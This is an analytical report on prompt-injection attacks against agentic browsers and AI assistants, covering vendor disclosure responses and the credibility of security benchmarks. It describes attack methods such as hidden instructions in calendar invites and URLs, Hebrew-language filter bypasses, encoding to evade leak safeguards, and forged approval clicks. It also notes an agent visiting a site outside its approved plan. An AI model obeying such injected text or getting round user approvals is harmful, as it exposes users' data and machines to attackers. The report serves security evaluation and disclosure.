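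The researchers needed only two free Google accounts to develop the Comet attack, one for the attacker and one for the victim. They sent invitations from one to the other and revised the text until it worked with many different requests. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes the finished attack as reliable but gives no success rate. Zenity also points out that this testing is noisy enough for a vendor to notice.

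The campaign also showed that hard boundaries limited the damage. Comet's agent could open files on the user's computer and reach localhost, the address through which programs on the same computer communicate. Zenity used this access to go from a web page to control of the whole machine. Google and Microsoft tried to block the Gemini and Edge agents from localhost, but Zenity quickly got around the blocks. Atlas allowed access to neither local files nor localhost, and Zenity's attacks on it did not go beyond the user's online accounts.

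Zenity considers Atlas the best protected of the agentic browsers it has tested. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes how all four of its soft boundaries failed, including a classifier for injected text and a rule that the agent must ask before sending a message. The researchers never broke a limit in the code that stopped the agent from pressing Amazon's final purchase button. Instead, they had the agent ask Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order.

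Assistants from different vendors shared some weaknesses. Writing the instructions in Hebrew helped the attacks get past protections in both Comet and Atlas, which suggests that both companies had mainly prepared for attacks in English. Atlas, Gemini and Edge trusted false entries that Zenity planted in the browsing history. In the University of Washington's same-origin tests of several AI browsers, Firefox AI Mode was the least risky and also had the most limited capabilities.

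### How the vendors responded

Zenity published dates for its reports to three of the vendors, which makes PleaseFix the easiest campaign to use for comparing response times.

| Report | Date of report | First response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet: theft of local files | 22 October 2025 | Perplexity acknowledged it on 4 December, after 43 days | First fix on 23 January 2026, after 93 days; second fix on 11 February, after 112 days |
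| Claude in Chrome: running scripts on any site | 27 December 2025 | Closed as "informative" on 27 January 2026, after 31 days | No patch by August 2026 |
| Claude in Chrome: account takeover | 12 January 2026 | HackerOne closed it as a duplicate the next day | Anthropic ruled it ineligible on 27 January; no patch by August |
| Atlas: WhatsApp and Amazon attacks | 11 January 2026 | OpenAI acknowledged it on 17 February, after 37 days | No patch by August |

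The vendors also judged the reports differently. Perplexity rated the Comet flaw critical and stopped the agent from opening local files. OpenAI acknowledged "meaningful risks" but didn't patch them. Anthropic labelled the report it received "informative", a category for reports that don't require a fix. Zenity also informed Google and Microsoft, but its summary of the campaign doesn't include dates or list what they fixed. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some of the five companies issued fixes and others argued that the behaviour was intended.

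Blocking these attacks would have limited some products more than others, so it would be unfair to read the table as a ranking of how much the companies care about security. Perplexity could block access to local files without limiting its browser much, since few people need an agent to read them. OpenAI could have stopped the Atlas attacks in the same way only by preventing the agent from reading one site and acting on another, which is much of what people used it for. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* likewise attributes the lack of a patch to this core capability.

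Vendors' responses to the University of Washington's reports support this reading. Perplexity had fixed the problem Zenity found, but it declined the university's reports, as did OpenAI. Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond, while the team had good exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave. A vendor's response seems to depend on how burdensome the fix would be as well as on the vendor's general attitude.

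A quick fix can also be incomplete. Four days after Perplexity's first fix, Zenity reported that it could still reach local files by writing their addresses in a different form. Zenity extended its deadline from 90 to 120 days, and Perplexity issued a second fix within that time. Zenity later got past the block again with another change to the address. Perplexity was right to use a hard boundary, but its filter had to recognise every form a file's address can take.

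Researchers also apply disclosure deadlines loosely. Zenity published the Comet attack 132 days after reporting it, once it had confirmed the second fix. It published the Claude and Atlas findings after about seven months, while the flaws were still unpatched. The vendors had far more than 90 days' notice, but their users were unaware of the problem during those months. Atlas users also had little time to act on the warning, since OpenAI had announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that the browser would stop working on 9 August, days after the conference.

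### Why a clean sweep is weaker evidence than it looks

Rehberger, Marzouk and Zenity each reported that every product in some group they tested was vulnerable. A researcher who can keep trying needs only one success per product, so these results are less surprising than they sound. If a product resists 95% of attacks and a researcher tries 90 independent attacks on it, the chance that at least one works is about 99%. The chance of breaking all of ten such products is still about 91%. Finding every product vulnerable therefore doesn't show whether the products were easy or fairly hard to attack.

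The researchers also chose which products to test. They had good reason to pick popular ones with broad permissions, since flaws in those affect more people, but broad permissions also make an attack more likely to do visible harm. An attack on a product with few capabilities, like Firefox AI Mode, makes a less striking demonstration. The results therefore describe the leading products well but shouldn't be extended to every AI assistant.

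Publicity influenced when and how the findings appeared. Rehberger scheduled talks at three events during his month of posts, and Zenity presented the main findings of both its campaigns at Black Hat. In the week of the 2026 conference, Zenity (2026) also announced $125 million in new funding and invited readers to a product demonstration. Its August presentation included the theft of local files from Comet, which Zenity had announced in March and Perplexity had already blocked, so a count of headlines would include that attack twice.

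The attacks are still real, and Perplexity itself reproduced the Comet flaw. But the labels deserve some caution. Zenity advertises PleaseFix as requiring "zero human intervention", although in each attack the user first gives the agent an ordinary task. In Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, one route to the user's Google Drive worked only if the user approved a plan that included access to it. The plan was misleading, and many people would have approved it, but it gave the user a chance to refuse.

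The most useful missing evidence is a record of failed attacks, which would show which defences work. Zenity's account of Atlas partly provides this. The researchers spent a couple of days on the purchase button without success, and they report that Atlas recognised and refused a simple malicious page that had been enough to hijack Comet. *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026), a summary of a talk by Zenity's co-founder, also says that hard boundaries in some browser agents made the attackers' work difficult. If researchers recorded every failure, a campaign could compare defences as well as list the products it had broken.

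## When does a demonstrated attack count as a vulnerability?

Vendors sometimes reject a report even though they accept that the attack works. In February 2026, LayerX showed that a calendar event could lead Claude's desktop app to run an attacker's code. According to CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), Anthropic didn't dispute the facts, and the disagreement was over who should have prevented the attack.

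A fair test is whether an attack gives an outsider power they didn't already have over someone who is using the product normally. Most of the disputed attacks below pass this test, though some threaten only a small group of users. Vendors reject or downgrade reports on six main grounds:

- The user approved the action.
- The attack lies outside the product's threat model.
- The attacker needs prior access or a malicious add-on.
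- The attack is only social engineering, meaning that it deceives a person and doesn't break into anything.
- The attack fails too often.
- The attack exploits a known limit of all language models.

### Attacks on users who gave permission

Desktop extensions connect Claude to other programs and services. Unlike browser extensions, they run without a sandbox and have full access to the computer. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a test in which the user asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and take care of them. One event contained plain-text instructions to download and run some code. Claude passed them to an extension that can run commands, and the code ran without a confirmation prompt. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and counted 50 affected extensions.

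Anthropic declined to fix a zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* quotes the company's reply that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", because users choose which extensions to install and what to let them do. A spokesperson added that for the attack to work, the victim must have "granted permission to run them without prompts". LayerX, which reported the flaw, presents the missing prompt as part of it and doesn't mention this condition.

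LayerX answers that calendar data should never reach a program that runs commands unless the user has explicitly agreed at least once. Its researcher Roy Paz also argues that AI tools need deep access to be useful, but their vendors don't accept responsibility when this access leads to harm. He wants a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who must secure each layer.

Anthropic is right that the precondition matters, but a user who lets Claude run commands unattended has not agreed to let strangers choose those commands. The user has probably thought about Claude's own mistakes, and may not realise that anyone who can add an event to the calendar can also give Claude instructions. Anthropic had not changed the product when LayerX published its findings, and gave no sign in its reply that it would.

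### Attacks that need prior access

In November 2025, the security firm SquareX reported that Perplexity's Comet browser contained an interface for running commands on the user's computer. Two built-in extensions, which users can't disable, could use it, and only Perplexity's web pages could communicate with those extensions. SquareX warned that an attacker who took over one of the pages or extensions could control users' computers. To demonstrate this, its researchers manually installed a malicious extension that impersonated a built-in one and used it to run ransomware.

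Perplexity called SquareX's findings about its Comet browser "fake security research", according to SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*. The company told the technology site TechRadar that a person would have to turn on developer mode and load the malware by hand. It also said that users must consent when they add a local tool and confirm any further command from that tool.

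SquareX replied that its researchers never saw a request for permission, and that other attack routes, such as a flaw in Perplexity's website, would require less from the user. Both companies may be right about consent if Perplexity was describing the normal process for adding a tool and SquareX's extension bypassed that process.

SquareX and Perplexity also disagree about how the problem was reported. SquareX says it reported the problem on 4 November and got no answer. Perplexity says it received only a link to a document it couldn't open, and that SquareX ignored its request for access.

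Perplexity changed the browser anyway, as a precaution. TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"* reports that after the change, SquareX's attack produced a message that the feature was not enabled. SquareX said that three outside researchers had repeated the attack.

The demonstration was weak evidence of danger to ordinary users, because few of them would install an extension in developer mode. But traditional browsers don't let extensions run commands on the computer, so a break-in at Perplexity could have done far more harm to Comet's users. Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* quotes SquareX's more modest request that Perplexity document the feature clearly and let users opt out.

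Manifold Security's attack on Claude for Chrome requires the attacker to control another browser extension that can run scripts on claude.ai. Such an extension can already see what the user does on that site, but the attack also lets it start tasks in the user's other accounts.

Claude for Chrome has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks a particular button on claude.ai. The extension never checks that a person made the click, so another extension can forge it. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google document and its comments. By default, the user must approve the task before Claude reads anything. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 with this default setting, and 9.6 for users who had switched on "Act without asking", because the task then runs without the user's approval.

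The list of nine tasks was a partial fix for ClaudeBleed, a flaw that LayerX disclosed in May 2026. ClaudeBleed let an extension with no special permissions send Claude any prompt. Anthropic's fix limited the tasks that other extensions could trigger, but did not restrict which extensions could trigger them, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*.

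Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's report the day after receiving it and then closed it. It said the ClaudeBleed report already covered the underlying problem and "remains open pending a complete fix". The Hacker News (2026) reports that the internal report for that fix was marked resolved before 9 June. On 7 July, Manifold found the same code in version 1.0.80, eight releases after the one it had reported. The Hacker News unpacked that version and confirmed the finding.

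Closing a duplicate report is normal practice, but it helps users only if the vendor fixes the original problem. Manifold says a one-line check would reject forged clicks. In September, *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) described ClaudeBleed as closed but didn't mention the forged click, so it remains unclear whether Anthropic has added the check.

Manifold also reported that a setting in the side panel's web address could switch off permission checks. A warning banner appeared only after the unattended session had started. Anthropic closed this report as informative, because only its own extension can create such an address. This reply is stronger, since an attacker would need to find another flaw to use this one. Manifold answers that such a flaw could appear in a later version, and that the panel should always start in the mode that asks for approval.

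### Attacks that deceive the user

In September 2025, Viktor Markopoulos of the security firm FireTail told Google that Gemini would read invisible characters in calendar invitations. vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* describes a meeting that Gemini told the user was optional, although its visible title was just "Meeting". The hidden text could also replace the organiser's identity and the meeting link. The attack didn't require the victim to accept the invitation.

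Google declined to act, saying that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks", according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. This argument has some merit, because a criminal can also lie about a meeting in an ordinary email.

However, the victim hears this lie from Google's own assistant and sees nothing suspicious in the calendar. Google could also remove the characters before they reach the model, but Cybersecurity News reports that Gemini's software passed them on unfiltered. In FireTail's tests, the trick failed against ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude but worked on DeepSeek and Grok.

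It is unclear whether Google has since changed how Gemini handles invitations. FireTail's later attack using text hidden in emoji (Security Boulevard, 2026) also had to include instructions telling the model how to decode the text, so it doesn't show whether Google has made that change.

Google gave the same reason for rejecting HashJack, an attack that hides instructions after the # sign in a web address. Cato Networks (2025) reported it to Google on 23 August 2025, and an engineer reproduced it within two days, but Google eventually marked it "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". Help Net Security's *New “HashJack” attack can hijack AI browsers and assistants* quotes Cato as explaining that Google doesn't treat control of a model's output, or even harmful instructions in it, as a security vulnerability.

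Microsoft and Perplexity fixed HashJack in their browsers, and Claude for Chrome was never vulnerable because it couldn't read that part of the address. Google's classification therefore reflects its policy more than any technical obstacle. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) notes that Google also excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme. That exclusion is easier to defend because users carry out jailbreaks themselves, whereas the calendar and HashJack attacks harm them.

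### Attacks the vendor can't reproduce or can't fix

Vendors can also doubt that an attack works at all. LayerX reported CometJacking to Perplexity on 27 August 2025. The attack used a link containing a prompt, which Comet treated as the user's own request. If the user clicked the link, Comet could collect data from their email and calendar and send it to the attacker. Comet had a safeguard against such leaks, but simple encoding of the data got past it.

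According to LayerX, Perplexity replied that it couldn't identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". Perplexity later gave a different account to Perrigo (2025), in *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity's Comet Could Make the Web Riskier*. A spokesperson said that the report had been poorly worded, that LayerX hadn't answered requests for clarification, and that Perplexity then "identified the issue independently and patched it".

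The patch shows that the problem was real, though a badly written report could explain the original response. Perplexity also knew how serious such thefts could be, because Trail of Bits had extracted Gmail data from Comet that April in an audit Perplexity had commissioned.

GitHub first dismissed the Comment and Control attack on its Copilot agent as a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. GitHub later paid the researchers. The two objections are hard to reconcile, since a company should usually be able to reproduce an issue it knows about.

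Failing to reproduce an attack is also weak evidence against it when a model's behaviour varies. If an attack works 20% of the time, an engineer who tries it five times has about a one in three chance of seeing it fail every time. Researchers could avoid some of these disputes by reporting how many times they tried an attack and how often it worked.

The objection that all models share the weakness is partly correct. Google acknowledges that new forms of indirect injection will keep appearing, and Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury says of his own findings, "This is not a bug we can patch away". Some vendors call the behaviour intended. In his summary of the PleaseFix talk, Bargury also describes features such as Comet's access to local files as "design choices, not vulnerabilities", but he is criticising the vendors for choosing to give their agents that access.

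Academic work supports him. The University of Washington team found that four of the seven browsers it tested created ways around the same-origin policy, and that browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer.

### How realistic were the five attacks?

To separate a serious vulnerability from a contrived demonstration, it helps to ask what the attacker must control, what an ordinary user would notice, how often the attack works, and how much harm it causes. The table covers all of these except how often the attack works, and also shows whether the attack is really a prompt injection.

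| Attack | What the attacker must control | What an ordinary user would notice | Harm | Prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude desktop extensions | An event in the calendar of a user who lets commands run without prompts | The odd event, if they read it first | Attacker's code runs on the computer | Yes |
| CometJacking | A link that the user opens | What looks like an ordinary question to the assistant | Theft of email and calendar data | Borderline |
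| SquareX's attack on Comet | A manually installed extension, or part of Perplexity's website or systems | The manual installation, or perhaps nothing by another route | Ransomware | No |
| Hidden characters in Gemini | An invitation, accepted or not | Nothing, unless they compare Gemini's answer with the calendar | False organiser and meeting link | Yes |
| Forged clicks in Claude for Chrome | Another extension that can run scripts on claude.ai | An approval box by default, but no prompt in "Act without asking" mode | Claude reads private mail, documents or calendar | No |

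Manifold classifies its attack as indirect prompt injection, but the attacker supplies no text. Claude receives a prompt that Anthropic wrote and carries it out correctly. The attack worked with Opus, Sonnet and Fable, and better training would not have stopped it. SquareX's attack didn't need a model. CometJacking is a borderline case of prompt injection because the attacker writes a prompt, but the browser presents it to the model as the user's request. A test of the model's resistance to injection would probably miss all three.

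None of the researchers published a success rate. This hardly matters for the forged click and SquareX's attack, because ordinary software accepts the attacker's request every time until the vendor changes the code. The omission matters more for the other three attacks, which depend on how a model responds. LayerX says its desktop attack works "reliably", which could mean on most attempts or on all of them.

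CometJacking is the strongest candidate for a serious vulnerability, since one click on an ordinary-looking link could expose private mail. The desktop attack does more harm but affects fewer people. LayerX counted more than 10,000 active users. If one in 20 had an extension that runs commands and had turned off the prompts, the attack would threaten about 500 people. A severity score of 10 doesn't reflect how many people are exposed, because it measures how bad the flaw is for an exposed user.

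The Gemini attack could reach almost anyone with a connected calendar, but it does little harm unless the victim acts on the false information. It is best described as a minor vulnerability that is easy to fix. The forged click is more serious, though a score of 9.6 looks high. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* (2026) says the tasks could unsubscribe a user from mailing lists or change sales records, but neither it nor The Hacker News describes private mail reaching the attacker.

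SquareX's attack is the least realistic as demonstrated, but Perplexity still changed its browser in response. It also changed the browser after initially rejecting the CometJacking report. A vendor's rejection of a report is therefore poor evidence that the product doesn't need a fix.

These attacks targeted the products customers use, unlike those in the competitions, whose organisers deliberately gave attackers extra information. The vendors' objections are mostly about the victim's settings and behaviour, which a researcher can choose to suit the attack.

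### Do approval prompts shift the blame?

A vendor that asks for approval before each risky action can say that the user accepted the risk. Critics answer that this blames users for failing at a task that few people can do well. Borah, who works for a company that sells security for AI agents, argues that users who see too many approval prompts eventually switch to a mode without them. He gives no measurements, but human reviewers in Anthropic's study missed most of the dangerous commands, which also suggests that approval prompts are a weak check.

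That result weakens Anthropic's defence that the user approved the action. Anthropic cites the result as a reason to let a classifier replace most approvals in Claude Code, but it rejected Wiz's GhostApproval report partly because the user had approved the edit. If most people miss a dangerous command, their approval is weak evidence that they accepted the danger. The defence is stronger for the desktop extensions, because a person may think harder about a permission they grant once than about one of many prompts in a day.

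The agent may also do something other than what the user approved. Borah reports that in testing, with no attacker involved, Claude for Chrome visited a website that wasn't in the approved plan. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* pointed out in 2024 that invisible text can lead people to approve instructions they can't see. ClaudeBleed didn't need the user's approval, because a malicious extension could keep sending approvals until Claude accepted one. Borah calls an approval step that a program can complete "a logging feature, not a control".

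Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome worked even in the mode that asks before acting, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* (2026). PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* (2026) says more cautiously that approval prompts didn't reliably stop every attack.

Approval prompts still have some value. In the forged-click attack, only the approval box stops another extension from making Claude read the user's mail, and an unexpected request to open Gmail might well make someone suspicious. It is reasonable to hold users responsible for an approval if the prompt described the action accurately, such prompts were rare enough for people to read, and only a person could answer them. GhostApproval and ClaudeBleed each broke one of these conditions.

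### Have criminals used prompt injection?

Attackers attempt prompt injection outside research, but evidence from 2026 suggests most attempts are crude. Last Week in AI (2026) reports that Google's researchers saw malicious attempts rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. They found few advanced attacks and little use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. The 32% increase doesn't show how common the attempts were or how many succeeded.

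Criminals may be getting better at attacking AI agents. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to target them. The same month, Zenity announced that it had found an active campaign to steal login details, hidden in skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent how to do particular tasks. Zenity announced a free service for checking skills at the same time, so it had a reason to publicise the threat. Users also install skills themselves, so this campaign isn't evidence that a stranger's email or web page can hijack an agent.

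There is less evidence that criminals have used the disputed attacks. Perplexity said that nobody had exploited CometJacking and that it knew of no attacks on Comet's users. PointGuard AI notes that Zenity's research didn't confirm widespread exploitation of PleaseFix. These statements are only partly reassuring, because a victim may never notice a successful injection and the vendor may have no reason to look for one.

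Google's findings that criminals lack sophistication give some support to vendors who call an elaborate attack unrealistic today. The findings are less reassuring about the simplest of the disputed attacks, the one on Claude's desktop extensions, which used plain text in a calendar event with nothing hidden or disguised.

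## Can testers who sell security services be trusted to grade models?

Most firms that grade AI models' resistance to attack also sell something that the grades help advertise. Their results can still be sound, but readers can tell only if the firm publishes its method. Gray Swan's competitions are better documented than most tests by firms that sell guardrails, which are products that filter a model's inputs or outputs.

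A guardrail seller gains when models look weak, because a customer who trusts the model has less reason to buy protection. A firm that AI labs pay for testing gains from keeping those labs as clients. Neither interest means a result is wrong. Guardrail sellers have good reason to search hard for real weaknesses, and a lab's paid tester may get access that nobody else has.

Problems with the method are better reasons to discount a result than the tester's commercial interest. If the tester keeps the prompts secret, nobody else can repeat the test or check whether the attacks were injections. A score of 40% means little without a baseline, such as other models' scores against the same attacks. Some posts also give more detail about the firm's product than about the test.

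A judge that too readily counts attacks as successful can distort a test's results the most. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited an injection benchmark that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even though the user's own task often required the same tool. When Shaw checked what the agent had done with the tool in the same recorded runs, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

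In the same benchmark, 39 of the 43 injected texts never reached the agent, but the software still counted them as attacks. One open model's reported rate of 62.8% fell to zero in the corrected test, even though the model read the injected text in 41 of the 43 attacks. A tester with nothing to sell could also make these software errors. The benchmark saved only overall percentages, so nobody could have found the errors from its published results.

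### Gray Swan's products and clients

Gray Swan deserves the closest look because so many vendors quote its tests. Link (2026), in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, counts 11 recent system cards that cite the company, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all of which are also customers. Gray Swan sells the Shade attack tool and a guardrail called Cygnal, and trains both on attacks from its Arena competitions. It also offers labs private tests before they release a model.

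The company therefore has conflicting interests, because alarming competition results help it sell Cygnal but may also embarrass the labs that pay it.

The labs were closely involved in the competitions. Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists Google DeepMind and Anthropic as sponsors of the 2025 challenge. Anthropic also proposed the later Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and made suggestions about its design and the paper, according to Dziemian and colleagues. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate in that competition.

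This looks bad, but the other results don't suggest that labs could get a good grade by taking part. Amazon and Meta also helped to design the scenarios, and their models were among the more vulnerable when the researchers reran successful attacks. Grok 4 did about as well as OpenAI's models in that test, although nobody from its developer, xAI, co-wrote the paper. Claude models have also done well in tests that Anthropic didn't help to design, such as LivePI. A lab that helps to choose scenarios may still gain a subtler advantage by favouring the kinds of attack it has already trained against.

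Gray Swan's safeguards deal with some of these concerns:

- **Anonymous models.** Hiding the models' names kept participants from favouring a company, but it does nothing about bias in the choice of scenarios.
- **Open test code.** Other researchers can run their own attacks in the same scenarios. However, Gray Swan published only 95 of the successful attacks, all of which had beaten Qwen and none of which worked on a closed model. Anyone who wants a score on the full benchmark has to ask Gray Swan.
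- **Government partners.** The British and American institutes commented on the scoring and received all the data, so they could recalculate the rates. This is the strongest safeguard, though both institutes co-wrote the paper and so aren't outside reviewers of it.

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, also chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Fortune (2025) reports that the committee can halt OpenAI's releases and that Kolter may attend all meetings of the for-profit company's board. Kolter is a senior author of the Arena paper, but its author list gives only his position at Gray Swan. His OpenAI role deserves clearer disclosure because he oversees the safety of some of the models in the test. There is no sign that this tie helped OpenAI, whose models did worse than Anthropic's.

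A recusal statement would help. When Paul Christiano, an adviser at the US government's CAISI, joined the same committee in September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation said he would recuse himself in his government role from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

### Can a lab be graded on attacks it has trained on?

After the Arena, Gray Swan gave each partner lab only the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones. In 2025, sponsors had received the full set. Labs can use the attacks to train more resistant models, which helps their customers but makes later scores harder to interpret.

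Suppose Anthropic trains its next model on the attacks it received, some of which are also in Gray Swan's Arena benchmark. A better score might show only that the model had learned to recognise those attacks. A lab that wasn't a partner wouldn't have received them, so comparing its score with Anthropic's would be unfair.

Removing exact copies from the benchmark wouldn't solve the problem, because near-copies would remain. Gray Swan also trains Shade on Arena attacks, so a lab that has trained on some of the same attacks may be partly prepared for Shade.

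A lab can still get a fair score if the test uses new scenarios and attackers who start work after the lab has finished training. Gray Swan plans to provide both through its quarterly competitions. Adaptive attacks also help, since the attacker can look for whatever the training missed. The stronger version of Shade had a high success rate against Claude Opus 5, which is some evidence that Gray Swan will give a paying client a bad result, though Anthropic made the decision to publish it.

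### Why models did so badly on Alice's benchmark

Alice, a security firm, found much higher failure rates than Gray Swan did. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, August 2026) reported results for eight models in 147 scenarios from fields such as finance, law and customer support. Experts wrote the attacks. Each model faced each scenario three times, and a jury of eight AI models scored every run for security from 0 to 10. A model failed a scenario if any of its three runs scored below 7.

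On average, the models failed 75% of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest failure rate, at 58%. In LivePI, only 1.9% of attacks outside group chats succeeded against the same model, and attack success rates in the Arena ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%.

Part of the gap arises because Alice fails a scenario if even one of three runs goes badly, so the failure rate per run could be as low as a third of the published figure. For Opus 4.6 that would be 19%, still far above the rates in the other tests. The Arena's rates also include participants' rough drafts, while Alice used one finished attack per scenario.

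Alice and Gray Swan also treat doubtful cases in opposite ways. In Gray Swan's Arena, a doubtful reply generally counted as a failed attack, which favoured the model. In Alice's test, the model had to score at least 7 to pass, so a doubtful run counted against it.

Alice's scenarios also test more than resistance to injected instructions. In one, an assistant summarises documents about a business deal. A memo from the other side falsely claims that legal privilege no longer applies, and the assistant fails if it includes the confidential legal analysis in its summary. Seven of the eight models failed. This is a realistic danger, but the result depends on the model's legal judgement as well as its willingness to obey a stranger. The harmful actions tested in the Arena were more clearly against the user's wishes.

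The eight models on Alice's jury can share the same bias. *INFUSE* checked its model judges by having people label 219 transcripts without seeing the judges' verdicts. Alice's announcement describes experts checking the scenarios but doesn't mention any human check of the jury's scores.

The announcement also gives inconsistent figures for a later test of newer models. Claude Opus 4.8's failure rate is 17% in the text but 24% (35 failures) in the table. The table's rates fit a total of 143 scenarios, not 147, and Alice doesn't explain the difference.

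Alice has a commercial interest in both bad scores and later improvements. It sells a guardrail called WonderFence and offers to train labs' models to fix the weaknesses it finds, then retest them. It says it already does this for leading labs but doesn't name them, so readers can't tell whether any of the improved models had such training. The benchmark is useful evidence that current models can mishandle plausible business requests, but its 75% figure can't be compared with an attack success rate from a competition.

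### Other tests by security firms

Lakera, which also sells a guardrail, published a more careful test. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) describes the b3 benchmark, which Lakera built with researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute. In an online game, 947 people attacked ten simulated agents and produced 194,331 different attacks. The researchers chose the 210 that worked best across seven models and ran each five times against 34 models.

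Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning on was the most secure. Reasoning improved most models' results, but larger models were not clearly safer than smaller ones. Each model's score averages how fully the attacks achieved their goals, so it isn't the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The score also combines direct and indirect attacks, so it doesn't measure resistance to indirect injection alone.

Lakera published the code but withheld the strongest attacks, partly to stop vendors from tuning their models to them. This is reasonable, but outsiders can't repeat the main test. The public attacks are much weaker, with an average score of 0.18 compared with 0.56 for the best 210. A vendor that ran only the public version would probably get a flattering result.

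SPLX, which sells attack testing and protection, tested GPT-5 with more than 1,000 attacks just after the model's release. SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) gives scores out of 100 under three sets of instructions, and higher scores are better.

| Instructions to the model | GPT-5, security | GPT-5, overall | GPT-4o, security | GPT-4o, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.26 | 11 | 81.95 | 29 |
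| Basic safety instructions | 43.27 | 57 | 52.37 | 81 |
| SPLX's own "hardened" instructions | 55.40 | 55 | 94.40 | 97 |

SPLX's security score combines jailbreaks, prompt injection and access to sensitive data, so readers can't tell from it how well GPT-5 resisted injection. The one attack that SPLX describes is a jailbreak. SPLX also leaves two strange results unexplained. GPT-4o's security score fell by 30 points when SPLX added basic safety instructions, and SPLX's own product slightly lowered GPT-5's overall score. Readers can't investigate these results because SPLX did not publish the full set of prompts. CyberScoop nevertheless reported that GPT-5 "completely fails on core security and safety metrics".

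NeuralTrust published its test of GPT-5 the same day. Jordà (2025), in *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling*, reports that a series of requests for a story led the model to give dangerous instructions. The user was the attacker throughout, so the test has no bearing on injection. It had one objective and recorded one success, which shows that the jailbreak was possible but not how often it worked.

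Reco, which helps companies monitor their AI agents, rated Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 favourably. *Inside Claude Fable 5* (Alfasi, 2026) gives the model a risk score of 0.044, where lower is safer. Only Claude Opus 4.8 did better, at 0.036, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.190. In one successful injection, a false note in a customer record led the agent to look up an unrelated company's deals.

Reco's figures warrant caution. The judge was Claude Opus 4.6, and the three safest models were all Claude models. Reco rechecked the Fable 5 runs that the judge had flagged but not those it had passed, which can remove false alarms but can't find attacks that the judge missed. Ten agents, 99 scenarios and three places for an attack make 2,970 possible combinations, but the test had only 431 runs, and Reco doesn't explain how it chose them.

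Fable 5 also returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. An empty response is safe, but an agent that often returns nothing may not be very useful. Reco points this out itself. It then recommends its own product because a safe model doesn't guarantee a safe agent, though it could have used a bad result to sell the product too.

Adversa AI rated 100 agents without attacking any of them. Its paper *The AI risk quadrant for agents* says the rating uses public evidence to score how exposed an agent is, how much damage it could do and what defences it has. The method and its weightings are public, so a buyer can apply them to other products. But Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026) announced that 98% of the agents were "critically vulnerable out of the box", when the rating had found only that they met the three conditions of the "lethal trifecta".

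News coverage made the rating sound even more like a test. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) credits "independent researchers" and doesn't mention that Adversa, which sells security for agents, led the project. The 11% are agents with high exposure and strong defences. The other 89% didn't all fail, because agents with low exposure and strong defences are in a separate category. Adversa also says that 83% of defences lack independent verification, by which it means that there is no good public evidence for them, not that they failed a test.

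### Who owns the testing firms?

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, whose open-source software many companies use to test AI models for prompt injection and other weaknesses. OpenAI (2026) said the purchase was still subject to closing conditions and that the open-source project would continue. Once the sale is complete, OpenAI will control a tool that customers may use to compare its models with those of its rivals. Anyone can inspect the open-source code for bias, but the owner decides which attacks to add and which weaknesses to work on first.

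Larger security companies have been buying other testing firms. Check Point bought Lakera, and the b3 paper now gives a Check Point contact address. Zscaler bought SPLX, according to DNV's *SPLX joins forces with Zscaler to secure the future of AI*. In May 2026, SecurityWeek reported that Akamai had agreed to buy LayerX, which found several of the flaws in ChatGPT, Claude and Comet. These sales affect independence less, because the firms already sold security products. But a larger owner may have business with AI vendors that the testing firm didn't have, so reports should name the owner.

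### Do the guardrails pass the same tests?

Guardrail sellers also publish flattering figures about their own products. Alice compared guardrails and found its own WonderFence the most reliable. Outside tests have been less favorable. Nasr and colleagues, for example, used adaptive attacks to get past every injection classifier they tested.

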